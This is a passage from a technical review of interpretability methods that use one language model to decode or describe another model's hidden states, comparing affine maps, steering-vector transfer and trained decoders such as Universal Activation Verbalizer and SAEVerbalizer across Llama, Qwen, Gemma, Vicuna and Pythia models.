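The hybrids work, so a lot of usable information passes between the two models. But none of them beats the small model on its own, and the Gemma hybrid is much worse than either of the models it combines. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from about 9% in the larger Gemma model to under 4% in the hybrid. This is a harder test than patching, because errors enter at every position.

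To see what gets lost, Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features into structural ones, such as a feature that responds to the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a feature for food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Descriptions of people and places depend mainly on semantic features, so a map may work well for one subject and fail for another.

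Chen and colleagues tested their map with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They computed vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language, mapped them to Gemma 2 9B, and tried them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The mapped German vector produced German 83% of the time, against 85% for a vector computed directly in the larger model. The mapped Greek vector produced Greek only 4% of the time, against 87% for the larger model's own vector. Yet the original Greek vector had worked 85% of the time in the small model, so the small model had a usable direction for Greek that the map failed to preserve. Languages that were more common in the fitting texts generally transferred better, as one would expect from a fit that minimises total error. A researcher who patched a state from a Greek text through this map could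 easily conclude, wrongly, that the small model hadn't represented the language.

Bello and colleagues also mapped steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, using layer 20 in both models. On 13 multiple-choice tasks, they compared the mapped vector with the larger model's own vector by measuring how strongly the larger model preferred one answer over the other under each. The two sets of preferences correlated at between 0.73 and 0.98, depending on the task. This is good evidence that many broad directions keep their effect under an affine map, though it comes from one pair of models.

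According to Bello and colleagues, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear network, fitted on the same data used to compute the steering vectors. Both choices make success easier to achieve but harder to interpret, because the nonlinear map has more capacity and its fitting data already included the behaviour it must transfer.

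Gorbett and Jana tested ridge maps between the final states of different models, fitting each map on 4,000 examples. They put the mapped state into the other model's output head, the last step that turns a state into token scores. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, Llama 3.2 1B scored 42% alone and Llama 3 8B scored 58%. The smaller model's states scored 36% with the larger model's head, and the larger model's states scored 58% with the smaller model's head. With so few questions, the gap between 36% and 42% could be chance, but the map did not appear to raise the small model's score towards the larger one's. That supports the view that an affine map holds few facts of its own. A decoder that receives the state at an early layer, however, can still add facts in its remaining layers, which are most of the model.

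Gorbett and Jana got 0% accuracy when they mapped middle layers between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and they conclude that models are linearly compatible only in their last one or two layers. But their test appears to send the mapped vector straight to the output head, much as the logit lens does, skipping the layers that would normally process it. Chen and colleagues ran those layers and got working hybrids from the middle of the network, although their models came from the same family. The 0% accuracy is therefore not evidence against patching into a middle layer.

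### Why successful steering does not guarantee accurate descriptions

A steering vector is an average over many texts (100 pairs of sentences in Chen and colleagues' work), so random errors that differ from one text to the next largely cancel. A description depends on a single state, whose errors don't average out. Steering also needs much less detail. To make Gemma 2 9B write German, the vector only has to point roughly towards German, because the larger model supplies the vocabulary and grammar. In a description of a person, the larger model could supply facts in the same way, and the reader wants to know which model the facts came from. Chen and colleagues also found that the mapped French vector worked far better than the larger model's own, at 69% against 9%, so a strong steering effect doesn't show that the map reproduced the larger model's direction.

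All of these studies also judge a map by how well it works for the larger model or imitates it. That standard is right for steering the larger model, but it fails for reading the small one wherever the two models encode different information about a text, because the fitting objective gives the best score to a map that replaces the small model's information with the larger model's.

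## What the first experiments with a larger decoder found

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried cross-model patching with two pairs of models, Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B and Pythia 6.9B with Pythia 12B. They weren't sure it would work, because differences in architecture or training might have made one model's states useless to the other. Their conference slides list two questions, "Is it possible to begin with?" and "Does it help with expressivity?" To answer the first, they tested whether the larger model could recover the smaller one's next-token prediction. To answer the second, they had the larger model describe people, places and other subjects.

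### Recovering the next token

The next-token experiment used passages from the Pile held out from the fit. The researchers took the smaller model's hidden state at the last token of a passage and patched it into the larger model as it processed the token-identity prompt. They then checked whether the larger model's next token matched the smaller model's own prediction for the passage. They repeated this for many combinations of source and target layer. The Vicuna pair has 32 × 40 = 1,280 possible combinations.

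The experiments used two scores. One of them, Precision@1, is the share of passages for which the decoder's top token matches the source model's. If the source model predicts the wrong next token, the decoder has to predict the same wrong token to count as correct.

Surprisal also measures how bad the misses are. If t is the decoder's top token and p(t) is the probability that the source model gave to t, the surprisal is −log p(t), and lower is better. (A caption in the paper's appendix mistakenly reverses the direction.) Suppose the small model gives "billion" a probability of 0.5, "million" 0.1 and "percent" 0.001. With natural logarithms, a decoder scores 0.7 for answering "billion", 2.3 for "million" and 6.9 for "percent", whereas Precision@1 treats the last two as equally wrong. No decoder can score below 0.7 here, because the small model gave no token a probability above 0.5.

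Precision reached about 0.7 for the Vicuna pair and 0.8 for the Pythia pair with the best of many layer combinations. Chance probably inflated these best values only slightly, since each value has a standard error of about one percentage point with 2,000 test passages. Surprisal followed the same pattern across layers.

Precision was higher where the source and target layers corresponded, which suggests that related models perform similar computations at similar depths. It was also higher when the researchers inserted the state at an early layer of the larger model. A likely reason is that early insertion leaves the decoder more layers in which to combine the state with the repetition pattern. Placeholder contamination can't explain the result, because it affects only the second and later tokens of an output, and this test scores the first. The advantage of early insertion is still a little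 surprising, because a least-squares map to an early layer is fitted to reproduce the larger model's own early states, and in self-decoding every method the researchers tried was poor at recovering predictions from the first ten layers.

How much we can learn about the small model from these scores depends on how often the two models agree. Suppose Vicuna 7B and 13B choose the same next token 75% of the time when each reads the same passage. If the map perfectly imitated the larger model's states, the decoder could output the larger model's prediction every time and score 0.75, despite being wrong whenever the models disagree. Passages where they disagree are therefore the better test of whether the decoder is reading the small model, but the published scores combine them with the rest.

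The result shows that the mapped state carries a lot of information about the passage. A single vector had to contain enough to pick the right token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, whichever model's prediction the decoder was expressing. But the experiment doesn't show that a larger decoder works better than a smaller one, because there is no score for Vicuna 7B or Pythia 6.9B decoding its own states. The published self-decoding results for this task come from LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J and Pythia 12B.

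### Describing people and places

The second experiment does make that comparison. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a dataset of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. They expected the models to have learned much less about the obscure ones. The source text was just the subject's name. They read the state at the last token of the name after each of the first ten layers, using the entity-description prompt and matching layer numbers. They then compared the output with a Wikipedia description of at most one sentence.

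The main score was RougeL, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the output, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the reference for Will Smith is "American actor".

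| Output | Words in common | Precision | Recall | RougeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American actor and rapper | 2 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| American firearms manufacturer | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| American actor who has won an Academy Award | 2 | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.40 |

The last description is correct and more informative than the reference, but it scores no better than one that wrongly describes a gun maker, because RougeL rewards a decoder for writing in Wikipedia's clipped style as well as for getting the subject right.

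The researchers also used Rouge1, which counts shared words in any order, and SBERT, a small neural network that turns each text into a vector so that paraphrases can score well.

Vicuna 13B's descriptions of Vicuna 7B's states generally scored higher than Vicuna 7B's own, for both popular and rare subjects. In their blog post, Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the cross-model curve as "almost always above" the self-decoding curve. The other two scores showed similar trends, so the gain is probably not just an artifact of RougeL. The researchers plot these results without listing the values, so the size of the gain is less clear than its direction.

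Part of the gain may come from the layer numbering. After an insertion at layer 10, Vicuna 7B has 22 layers left and Vicuna 13B has 30. The original placeholder, "x", remains available in 31% of the smaller decoder's layers and 25% of the larger one's. Contamination from the placeholder may therefore affect the larger model less, even if that model is no better at interpreting the state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that contamination lowered scores in self-decoding, where both Vicuna models improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse.

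### The larger Pythia was the worse decoder

Pythia 6.9B scored higher than Pythia 12B when each model described its own hidden states, and using Pythia 12B to describe Pythia 6.9B's states did not improve the scores.

Yet Pythia 12B is the better language model on ordinary benchmarks. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, compares the models on two tests after 93,000 training steps. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the 12B model got 68.4% right and the 6.9B model 65.7%. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, they scored 75.5% and 74.1%. The PIQA gap could be due to chance, but neither result suggests that the smaller model should be the better decoder.

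Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia may be biased towards generating output at the expense of identifying what its input refers to. If so, its early hidden states would contain less about the subject. Pythia 12B may also identify the subject well but describe it in a way that scores badly. Some of the published self-decoding examples fit this second explanation. Given the last token of "Nineteen Eighty-Four", Pythia 12B wrote about the Four Seasons at layers 1 and 2 and a Chinese football club at layer 3, then identified the novel at layer 4. At layer 7, it gave "George Orwell: British novelist". For George Washington at layer 10, it listed four American presidents, starting with Washington. A reader can tell from these outputs that the model has found the right subject, but the outputs would lose points against a one-line reference.

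Self-decoding can't distinguish these explanations, because Pythia 12B supplies both the state and the description. The lack of improvement from cross-model patching is also compatible with both. If Pythia 12B's only weakness is its early states, it should do better with states from the smaller model, unless the map removes their extra information. That could happen if Pythia 12B's own early states contain little about the subject, because the fit would then treat the extra information as noise. Inserting the smaller model's early states at a somewhat later layer of Pythia 12B would be a better test.

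The map probably didn't fail completely, since the Pythia pair reached the higher precision in the next-token experiment. But that score came from the best combination of layers, and a map that works well there can still work badly in the first ten layers.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to decoder quality. A good decoder has to take an unfamiliar vector in the middle of a prompt and continue the pattern, which a benchmark like LAMBADA doesn't measure. Training may matter as much as size. The Vicuna models had extra training on instructions and conversations, while the Pythia models were trained only to predict text. A researcher can test a candidate decoder beforehand by having it describe its own hidden states, although the result also depends on how informative those states are.

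Two pairs of models are too few to show how often size helps. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains its decoders for the task, reports that larger decoders generally do better, but also that models decoding another model's states perform about as well as models decoding their own. Each of the original pairs came from a single model family, and Li and colleagues later found that patching between families mostly failed.

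### Does a higher score mean a better reading?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude from the Vicuna curves that cross-model patching produces text more "contextually aligned with the input representation" from the smaller model. But true statements about the subject raise the text's similarity to Wikipedia whichever model supplied them, and an accurate report of a mistake by Vicuna 7B lowers it.

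A simple model shows why the score can't settle the matter. Let p be the share of subjects that the decoder correctly identifies from the hidden state, a its average score when it identifies the subject, and b its average score when it doesn't. Its overall score is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Decoding the state more accurately raises p, while having learned more facts or producing text more like Wikipedia's raises a. Suppose, for illustration, that the small decoder has p = 0.6, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, for an overall score of 0.28. A larger decoder that extracts more from the small model's state, and so identifies more subjects (p = 0.8), scores 0.34. A larger decoder that identifies the same subjects but describes them better (a = 0.5) also scores 0.34, even though it extracts no more from the state.

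Missing facts probably explain only a small part of the larger decoder's gain on the 200 most popular subjects. Wikipedia's short descriptions contain little more than "American actor" or "Country in the Middle East", and Vicuna 7B very likely knows that much about famous people and places. The larger decoder more likely identifies the subject more often or follows the format more closely. Its extra knowledge could matter more for obscure subjects. Guesswork can also help, since a decoder that recovers only a Polish-looking surname might write "Polish politician" and match a word or two of the reference without knowing anything about the person.

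In their self-decoding examples, Hussein and colleagues had another language model, PaLM 2, rate each description's similarity to Wikipedia's on a ten-point scale. This should reduce the penalty for unusual phrasing, but correct facts still raise the score regardless of which model they came from.

A few more runs of the same experiment would narrow things down.

| What the decoder receives | Decoder | In the published curves? |
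|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B's state | Vicuna 7B | yes |
| Vicuna 7B's state, mapped | Vicuna 13B | yes |
| Vicuna 13B's state | Vicuna 13B | yes |
| the name as ordinary text | Vicuna 13B | no |
| the name as ordinary text | Vicuna 7B | no |

The published curves allow a comparison between Vicuna 13B decoding Vicuna 7B's states and Vicuna 13B decoding its own. Because the decoder is the same, its knowledge and writing style explain little of any difference in scores. Similar scores at a given layer would mean that the mapped states work about as well as the decoder's own. A lower score for the mapped states could come from errors in the map or from information that Vicuna 7B lacks. Neither result would show which model supplied the facts, since Vicuna 13B can add the same ones both times.

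To find that out, one would need to replace the "x" in the prompt with the name itself and see what Vicuna 13B writes when it has nothing to decode. If it scores about as well from a mapped state as from the name, then recovering the name is enough to explain the result, and there is no evidence that Vicuna 7B's state contained any facts about the subject. If it scores clearly higher from the state, the state may add something that Vicuna 13B doesn't produce from the name alone.

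Giving Vicuna 7B the names as text would also be useful. If Vicuna 13B beats it by as much on plain names as on hidden states, the larger model's advantage probably has little to do with reading hidden states. These runs would take little compute, because each needs only 400 short prompts per model.

Even without these missing runs, the results imply that Vicuna 7B's mapped states carry enough information to tell many of the subjects apart. The larger decoder's descriptions scored higher than Vicuna 7B's own at nearly every layer. A decoder that got no usable information from the mapped vector could hardly do that, because it would write much the same thing for all 400 subjects, however many facts it had learned in training. It could still score a little, since many subjects share words like "American". The map had little chance to learn the answers, because it was fitted without the Wikipedia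 descriptions.

Changes in score from layer to layer are also more informative about the source model than the overall height of the scores. The decoder has the same stored facts whichever source layer the state comes from, so those facts alone can't make its descriptions improve from one layer to the next. In self-decoding, the scores rose over the first five layers even though the target layer was also getting later, which should make placeholder contamination worse. That rise is good evidence that the states themselves were changing as the model combined the parts of each name. A cross-model curve can be read the same way, although each layer has its own map, which complicates the comparison.

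## Larger models trained to read a smaller model's states

In the Vicuna and Pythia experiments, the researchers fitted only the map, by least squares, and left the decoder's weights unchanged, so the larger model had no practice in reading inserted vectors. Later studies give it practice. A researcher collects vectors from the source model, pairs each one with a correct description, and adjusts the map, the decoder's weights, or both until the decoder writes those descriptions. If v is the source vector, f is the map and y is the correct description, training minimises

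−log p(y | f(v), prompt),

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the whole description.

Most of these studies use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-64 correction, this means training about 520,000 parameters instead of 17 million.

Training improves decoding substantially. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Llama-3.1-8B used one of its own hidden states to answer questions about a text. Its RougeL score rose from 0.071 with untrained patching to 0.286 after training. But a trained decoder also learns what correct answers usually look like and can score points without reading the state, so controls matter more here than with untrained decoders.

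### Learning to describe single features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used Llama-3.1-8B as the source model and compared several decoders, including a copy of the source and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They trained the decoders on features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a hidden state into parts that are easier to interpret. It computes

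z = g(Uh + c) and ĥ = Vz + d,

where h is the hidden state, g is a function that sets most entries of z to zero, and ĥ is a reconstruction of h. For Llama-3.1-8B, z has about 131,000 entries per layer, 32 times as many as h. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of V is that feature's direction in the model's hidden space. A feature might respond to city names, for example, and be inactive on nearly everything else.

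The researchers prompt the decoder with a question about what one such direction encodes, and insert the direction in place of a token vector before the first layer. They train the decoder to answer with a short label from Neuronpedia, a public database. Language models generate these labels by looking for what a feature's strongest examples have in common. When the decoder needs a map, the researchers use a separate matrix, called a projection, for each source layer. They train the projections together with the decoder. For the 70B model, each projection turns 4,096 numbers into 8,192 and has about 34 million entries.

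The researchers tested the decoders on 1,550 features left out of training. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. They also used a simulator score, which needs no label. A separate language model, the simulator, reads the description and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature responds at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. The real responses are the dot products of the feature's direction with the source model's hidden states.

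Suppose a feature responds to city names, and its responses to the six words of "She flew to Paris on Monday" are 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The simulator, given the description "city names", predicts 1 at "Paris" and 0 elsewhere, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual responses. If the description is "days of the week", it predicts 1 at "Monday" and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation is −0.17.

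Unlike similarity to Wikipedia, this score depends on how the source model responds to text, so a decoder can't raise it by adding true facts about Paris. The score also works for complete hidden states, which the decoders weren't trained on. A good description of such a state lets the simulator predict where similar states occur in the source model.

### The 70B model lost to a copy of the source

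All scores in the table are scaled to 100, and standard errors are one point or less.

| Decoder | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Complete hidden states, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
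| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

In one of the two 70B rows, the projection started as random numbers. In the other, the researchers first fitted it to the 70B model's own hidden states on web text, then trained it further with the decoder. The initial fitting raised the score on complete hidden states from 12.6 to 33.8.

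On features, the kind of vector it was trained on, the 70B model with the pre-trained projection scored two points below the copy of the source model according to the judge, and their simulator scores were level. On complete hidden states, which cross-model patching is meant to read, it scored 16 points below the copy. It even scored below the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the training feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the vector and copies its label. That method uses no language model, but it works entirely in the source model's own space, so it doesn't need to map vectors into another model's space.

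The untrained 8B model, with about one-ninth of the parameters, also beat the 70B model trained on labelled features, scoring 43.3. This score is inflated because the researchers inserted each vector at five different lengths and kept the best description.

The drop may have occurred because the training used only feature directions. A complete hidden state is a sum of many features plus a constant part, and training on single features can make a projection better at translating them but worse at translating such sums. The copy of the source model has an advantage because its layers already process these sums. Li, Guo and colleagues didn't test a 70B decoder trained on complete hidden states. Such a test would show how much of the gap remains.

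The comparison also puts the larger model at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers trained it only with LoRA. LoRA didn't hurt the 8B model's performance, as the first two rows show, but that model had no unfamiliar space to learn. LoRA also restricted the 70B model's projections, so the random projection stayed a random matrix with a low-rank correction, and its score of 12.6 is weak evidence of what a larger decoder can do. LoRA can't fully explain the low scores, though, because Qwen3-8B scored only 21.1 on complete hidden states even with all its weights trained.

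The labels are noisy too. The Neuronpedia labels got a simulator score of 43.3, lower than the scores of the best trained decoders. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed more than 40 of those scores to a poor label. Differences of a few points in the judge's column therefore mean little, but the 16-point gap on complete hidden states doesn't depend on the labels used for judging.

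### Privileged access or matching vectors?

Li, Guo and colleagues designed the experiment to test their "privileged access hypothesis", which says that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations. They conclude that the hypothesis holds even when the other model is more capable.

Llama-3-8B is an earlier model than the source, yet it described the source's features and hidden states just as well. This suggests a simpler explanation than a model's access to itself, which is that the two models have nearly identical hidden spaces. Li, Guo and colleagues measured this similarity by directly comparing the two models' hidden states for the same text and by comparing where in a text the source's features respond.

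| Decoder | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of feature responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Decoders with higher similarity generally produced better descriptions, with a few exceptions, such as the 70B model's good simulator score on features. However, four decoders are a small sample, and they differ in more than similarity. The measure also depends on the orientation of the axes, so two spaces that differ only by a rotation can get a similarity near zero. A better map might therefore still connect Qwen3-8B to Llama, despite their similarity of 0.1%. The comparison between the two 70B decoders is stronger evidence, because they are the same model and differ only in the starting projection.

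The decoder's ability also matters when the two models' hidden-state spaces are close. In a smaller test with Gemma-2-9B as the source, a fine-tuned copy of the source scored 43% with the judge, the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 57%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34%. The instruction-tuned version presumably decoded better than the source itself because it follows the prompt better and its hidden states differ only slightly from the source's.

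A copy of the source model also has an advantage unrelated to reading vectors. It tends to give the same answers as the source, so it can use its own answer as a guess. A larger decoder that did this would be guessing from the larger model's answer, which may differ from the source's. This showed in another task, where the decoder reads a prompt and predicts what the source will answer after a researcher replaces one of the source's hidden states. With Qwen3-8B as the source, a trained copy got the outcome exactly right 64.0% of the time, against 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. A copy trained without the replacement vector still got 59.9%, keeping more than half of the lead over Llama.

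Studies have had mixed results on whether models know their own behaviour better than other models do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own after training on the same data. Both studies tested explanations or predictions of outputs, so they don't bear directly on hidden states. For methods that read hidden states, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that initialising the decoder from the source model usually works better than initialising it from another model, and counts this as indirect evidence for privileged access. The result is at least as good evidence that a decoder works better when its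 vectors match the source model's.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) use "privileged access" more strictly, for reports that the input alone could not support. They re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its own hidden states. A simple classifier that saw only the input's token vectors predicted the labels at least as well, so a task built from hidden states does not necessarily require access to them. The hypothesis of Li, Guo and colleagues concerns only which decoder is more accurate, and a decoder can be more accurate without recovering any information specific to the source model.

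### Soft tokens and a much larger map

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes a system that decodes hidden states from many source models with one decoder. Its map is far more flexible than an affine one. A matrix first turns the hidden state into eight vectors of the decoder's size. Then 64 learned vectors, called queries, gather information from these eight through two rounds of attention. This produces 64 soft tokens, which are vectors that enter the decoder as token vectors do but don't correspond to any word. They come before the question, so the decoder processes them like a passage of text.

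For Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen3-4B decoder, the map has about 241 million parameters, more than ten times as many as the affine map for Vicuna. Each source model and layer needs its own map.

Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder is frozen and the map learns to produce soft tokens from which the decoder can write out the original text. Each text has at most 64 tokens, and the map gets only one hidden state from each text. In the second stage, the map and a LoRA correction to the decoder are trained together to answer questions about the text. This stage uses about 950,000 questions and answers, which cover facts (such as which country a place is in), tone, topic and summaries.

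A trained decoder can be reused for another source model. In adapter-only transfer, the researchers keep the decoder and its LoRA correction fixed and train only a new map for the new source. A Qwen3-4B decoder trained on Qwen3-4B's hidden states and then given a new map for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.257 on RougeL, against 0.274 with full training on Llama. In the other direction, transfer scored slightly higher than full training, at 0.260 against 0.254. In the second stage, the decoder therefore seems to learn mostly how to answer such questions, while the map accounts for most of the adaptation to a particular source model.

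### Decoders from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

To test the effect of decoder size, the researchers trained four Qwen3 decoders to read hidden states from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, the last row shows Llama-3.1-8B decoding its own states with the same method. Token F1 measures shared words in any order, and BERTScore uses another neural network to compare meaning.

| Decoder | RougeL | Token F1 | BERTScore |
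|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.294 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.309 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.297 | 0.379 |

Larger decoders generally did better. The paper's table shows the 8B decoder ahead of the 4B one on every measure of the generated answers except BERTScore, where the two are practically tied, but the paper's text says the 8B decoder did worse on every measure.

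Larger decoders did better mainly on facts and summaries. Scores on questions about tone and topic hardly changed with decoder size, which suggests that even a small decoder can use such coarse information once the map provides it.

Only the 14B decoder is clearly larger than the source. Moving from the 8B to the 14B Qwen decoder raised RougeL by 0.013 and BERTScore by 0.020, and put Qwen ahead of Llama's self-decoding on all three measures. This is the best result so far for a larger decoder from a different family, but the lead over self-decoding is only about 0.01. When the researchers compared self-decoding with the 4B decoder on the same 1,500 questions, the margin of error was also about 0.01, and they didn't publish such a comparison for the 14B decoder.

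Qwen3-14B's scores as a decoder may also be inflated, because it wrote the questions and reference answers for both training and testing. Its natural wording is likely to resemble the references, and all three measures give higher scores to similar wording. Every decoder learns that style to some extent during fine-tuning, but Qwen3-14B starts with it. A 14B model from a third family would be a fairer test. The paper also lists training settings for a 32B decoder, but its comparison of sizes stops at 14B.

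Using a decoder from another family lowered scores surprisingly little. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.286 on RougeL when decoding its own states, and Qwen3-8B, which is nearly the same size, scored 0.283 when decoding them. With Gemma-3-4B as the source, self-decoding and a Qwen3-4B decoder gave indistinguishable results. Self-decoding had a fairly consistent advantage on factual questions, where a small error in translating the states can turn one name into another.

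### What the decoders could answer without the hidden state

To find out how much the decoder could guess, the researchers removed or scrambled parts of the system. The ordinary decoder, with no soft tokens and no fine-tuning, did badly, especially on facts. Adding soft tokens from an untrained map didn't help. A fine-tuned decoder that received no soft tokens did much better on questions about tone and topic, because it had learned what typical answers look like, but it was still much weaker on facts and summaries. The complete system did better than all of these versions on both kinds of question, and better than a version trained on hidden states paired with the wrong texts.

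These controls show that the decoder gets facts about the text from the hidden state. But they appear to cover only the default decoder, Qwen3-4B, as the paper reports no such control for the other sizes. A 14B model can probably guess better than a 0.6B model from the question alone, so some of the improvement with size may come from better guessing. Running the control at every size and subtracting its score from the decoder's would settle this with little extra work.

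The subtraction would still not remove guesses based on part of the hidden state. One test text reads "Bacqueville is a commune in the Eure department in Normandy in northern France", and the question is which country Bacqueville is in. If the hidden state kept only "Normandy", a decoder could still answer "France" using geography learned in training. It couldn't make that inference without the hidden state, so the subtraction would count the whole answer as information from the hidden state. A larger decoder can make more inferences of this kind.

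The answers are also less accurate than the averages might suggest. Two language models graded a sample of the answers Qwen3-4B gave when decoding its own hidden states. On factual questions, they judged the topic at least partly right in 64–70% of cases, but the details in only 24–30%. For example, one text reported that Syria was pulling security forces out of parts of Lebanon. The decoder got the region and subject right but the event wrong, writing that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees.

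### A 27B decoder for 1B and 4B models

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tested a setup closer to the original idea, with a larger decoder from the same family and an affine map. They trained Gemma-3-27B on 48,000 labelled examples to describe its own sparse-autoencoder features, then gave it features from Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B, which were not in its training data.

They fitted the maps on ordinary web text, pairing hidden states from about a quarter of the way through each model. During training, they froze the 27B model's layers up to the point of insertion. This keeps its hidden space there unchanged, so a map fitted to the original model still fits the trained one. A feature is a direction to be added to a hidden state, so only the matrix part of the map matters. If f(h) = Ah + b and v is the feature's direction, then

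f(h + v) − f(h) = Av,

and the constant b cancels.

For comparison, each small model was trained to describe its own features. Each score is the percentage of 1,000 features whose descriptions agreed with their Neuronpedia labels, as judged by another language model. The strict set contains features with the clearest labels.

| Source of the features | Decoder | Ordinary set | Strict set |
|---|---|---|---|
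| Gemma-3-1B | itself, 12,000 examples | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | itself, 24,000 examples | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | itself, 24,000 examples | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | itself, 48,000 examples | 52.3 | 56.1 |

Meng and colleagues describe the 1B result as an improvement, but it is very small. On the ordinary set, the 1B model with less training beat the 27B decoder. On the strict set, the 27B decoder led by 2.7 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 features. A third set of 200 features showed a larger gain, but the researchers had used that set to choose which version of the map to keep. For the 4B model, the larger decoder was clearly worse on both the ordinary and strict sets.

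The 27B model describes its own features much better than either small model describes its own, but this ability doesn't fully carry over to mapped features. One likely cause is errors in the map. Another is that small models' features may be harder to describe, or may respond to patterns that don't occur in the 27B model. The experiment can't separate these two causes. It does show that a decoder 27 times the size of the source did about as well as self-decoding when the source was too weak to describe its own features, and worse when the source was reasonably good at it.

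Meng and colleagues needed to filter the labels because, in a sample of 200 features from the 27B model, they found only 23 with both a coherent pattern and an accurate Neuronpedia label. Li, Guo and colleagues trained on Neuronpedia labels for a different model and don't mention a similar filter.

### When does size pay?

These results differ mostly because training had aligned some decoders better than others with the vectors they had to read. A 70B decoder did much worse than an 8B copy of the source, while a 14B decoder from an unrelated family did slightly better than self-decoding.

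In the Llama study, each projection was a single matrix, trained on features and tested on complete hidden states. The soft-token system used a 241-million-parameter map, trained on hundreds of thousands of hidden states of the same kind it was tested on. The 70B decoder also performed nearly as well as the copy of the source model when it was tested on the kind of vector it had trained on. Poor alignment seems to hurt decoding most when the input is unlike the training data, and researchers usually want to read hidden states because they don't know in advance what is in them.

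The amount of training data matters for the same reason. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of the full set, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 44 on complete hidden states, which is 89% of its final score. Qwen3-8B scored no higher than 21 with all the data, and the 70B model scored no higher than 34. Li, Guo and colleagues didn't measure how the 70B model's score grew with data.

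A larger decoder makes better use of signals it can already interpret. Within the Qwen3 family, where every decoder had the same kind of map and the same training, scores rose with size. With a simple map or little training data, the loss from poor alignment outweighs the gain from size. A 1.7B decoder also did much worse when it read larger Qwen3 models through affine maps. *VERS* (2026) reports that a second network, using the decoder's descriptions, reconstructed 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model's own hidden states, but only 33–39% for the larger models.

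A better training method can matter more than either size or alignment. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct a text from one hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored them, and trained the decoder to favor the better ones. A separate model then answered questions using only the reconstruction. Before this preference training, Llama scored 0.458 when decoding its own hidden states, while Qwen3-4B, a model from another family and half the size, scored 0.389. After four rounds, Qwen had overtaken Llama, scoring 0.624 to Llama's 0.608. The same language model supplied the training scores and graded the final answers, so part of this gain may come from learning to write text that this model scores highly. Over a third of Qwen's reconstructions had also become highly repetitive.

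The sensible first choice for reading a small model's hidden states is therefore a fine-tuned copy of that model, or a close relative that follows instructions better. A larger decoder is worth using when the small model is too weak to learn the task, as Gemma-3-1B may be, and there is enough data to train a good map on the kind of hidden state the researcher wants to read.

### Scores for reading the text

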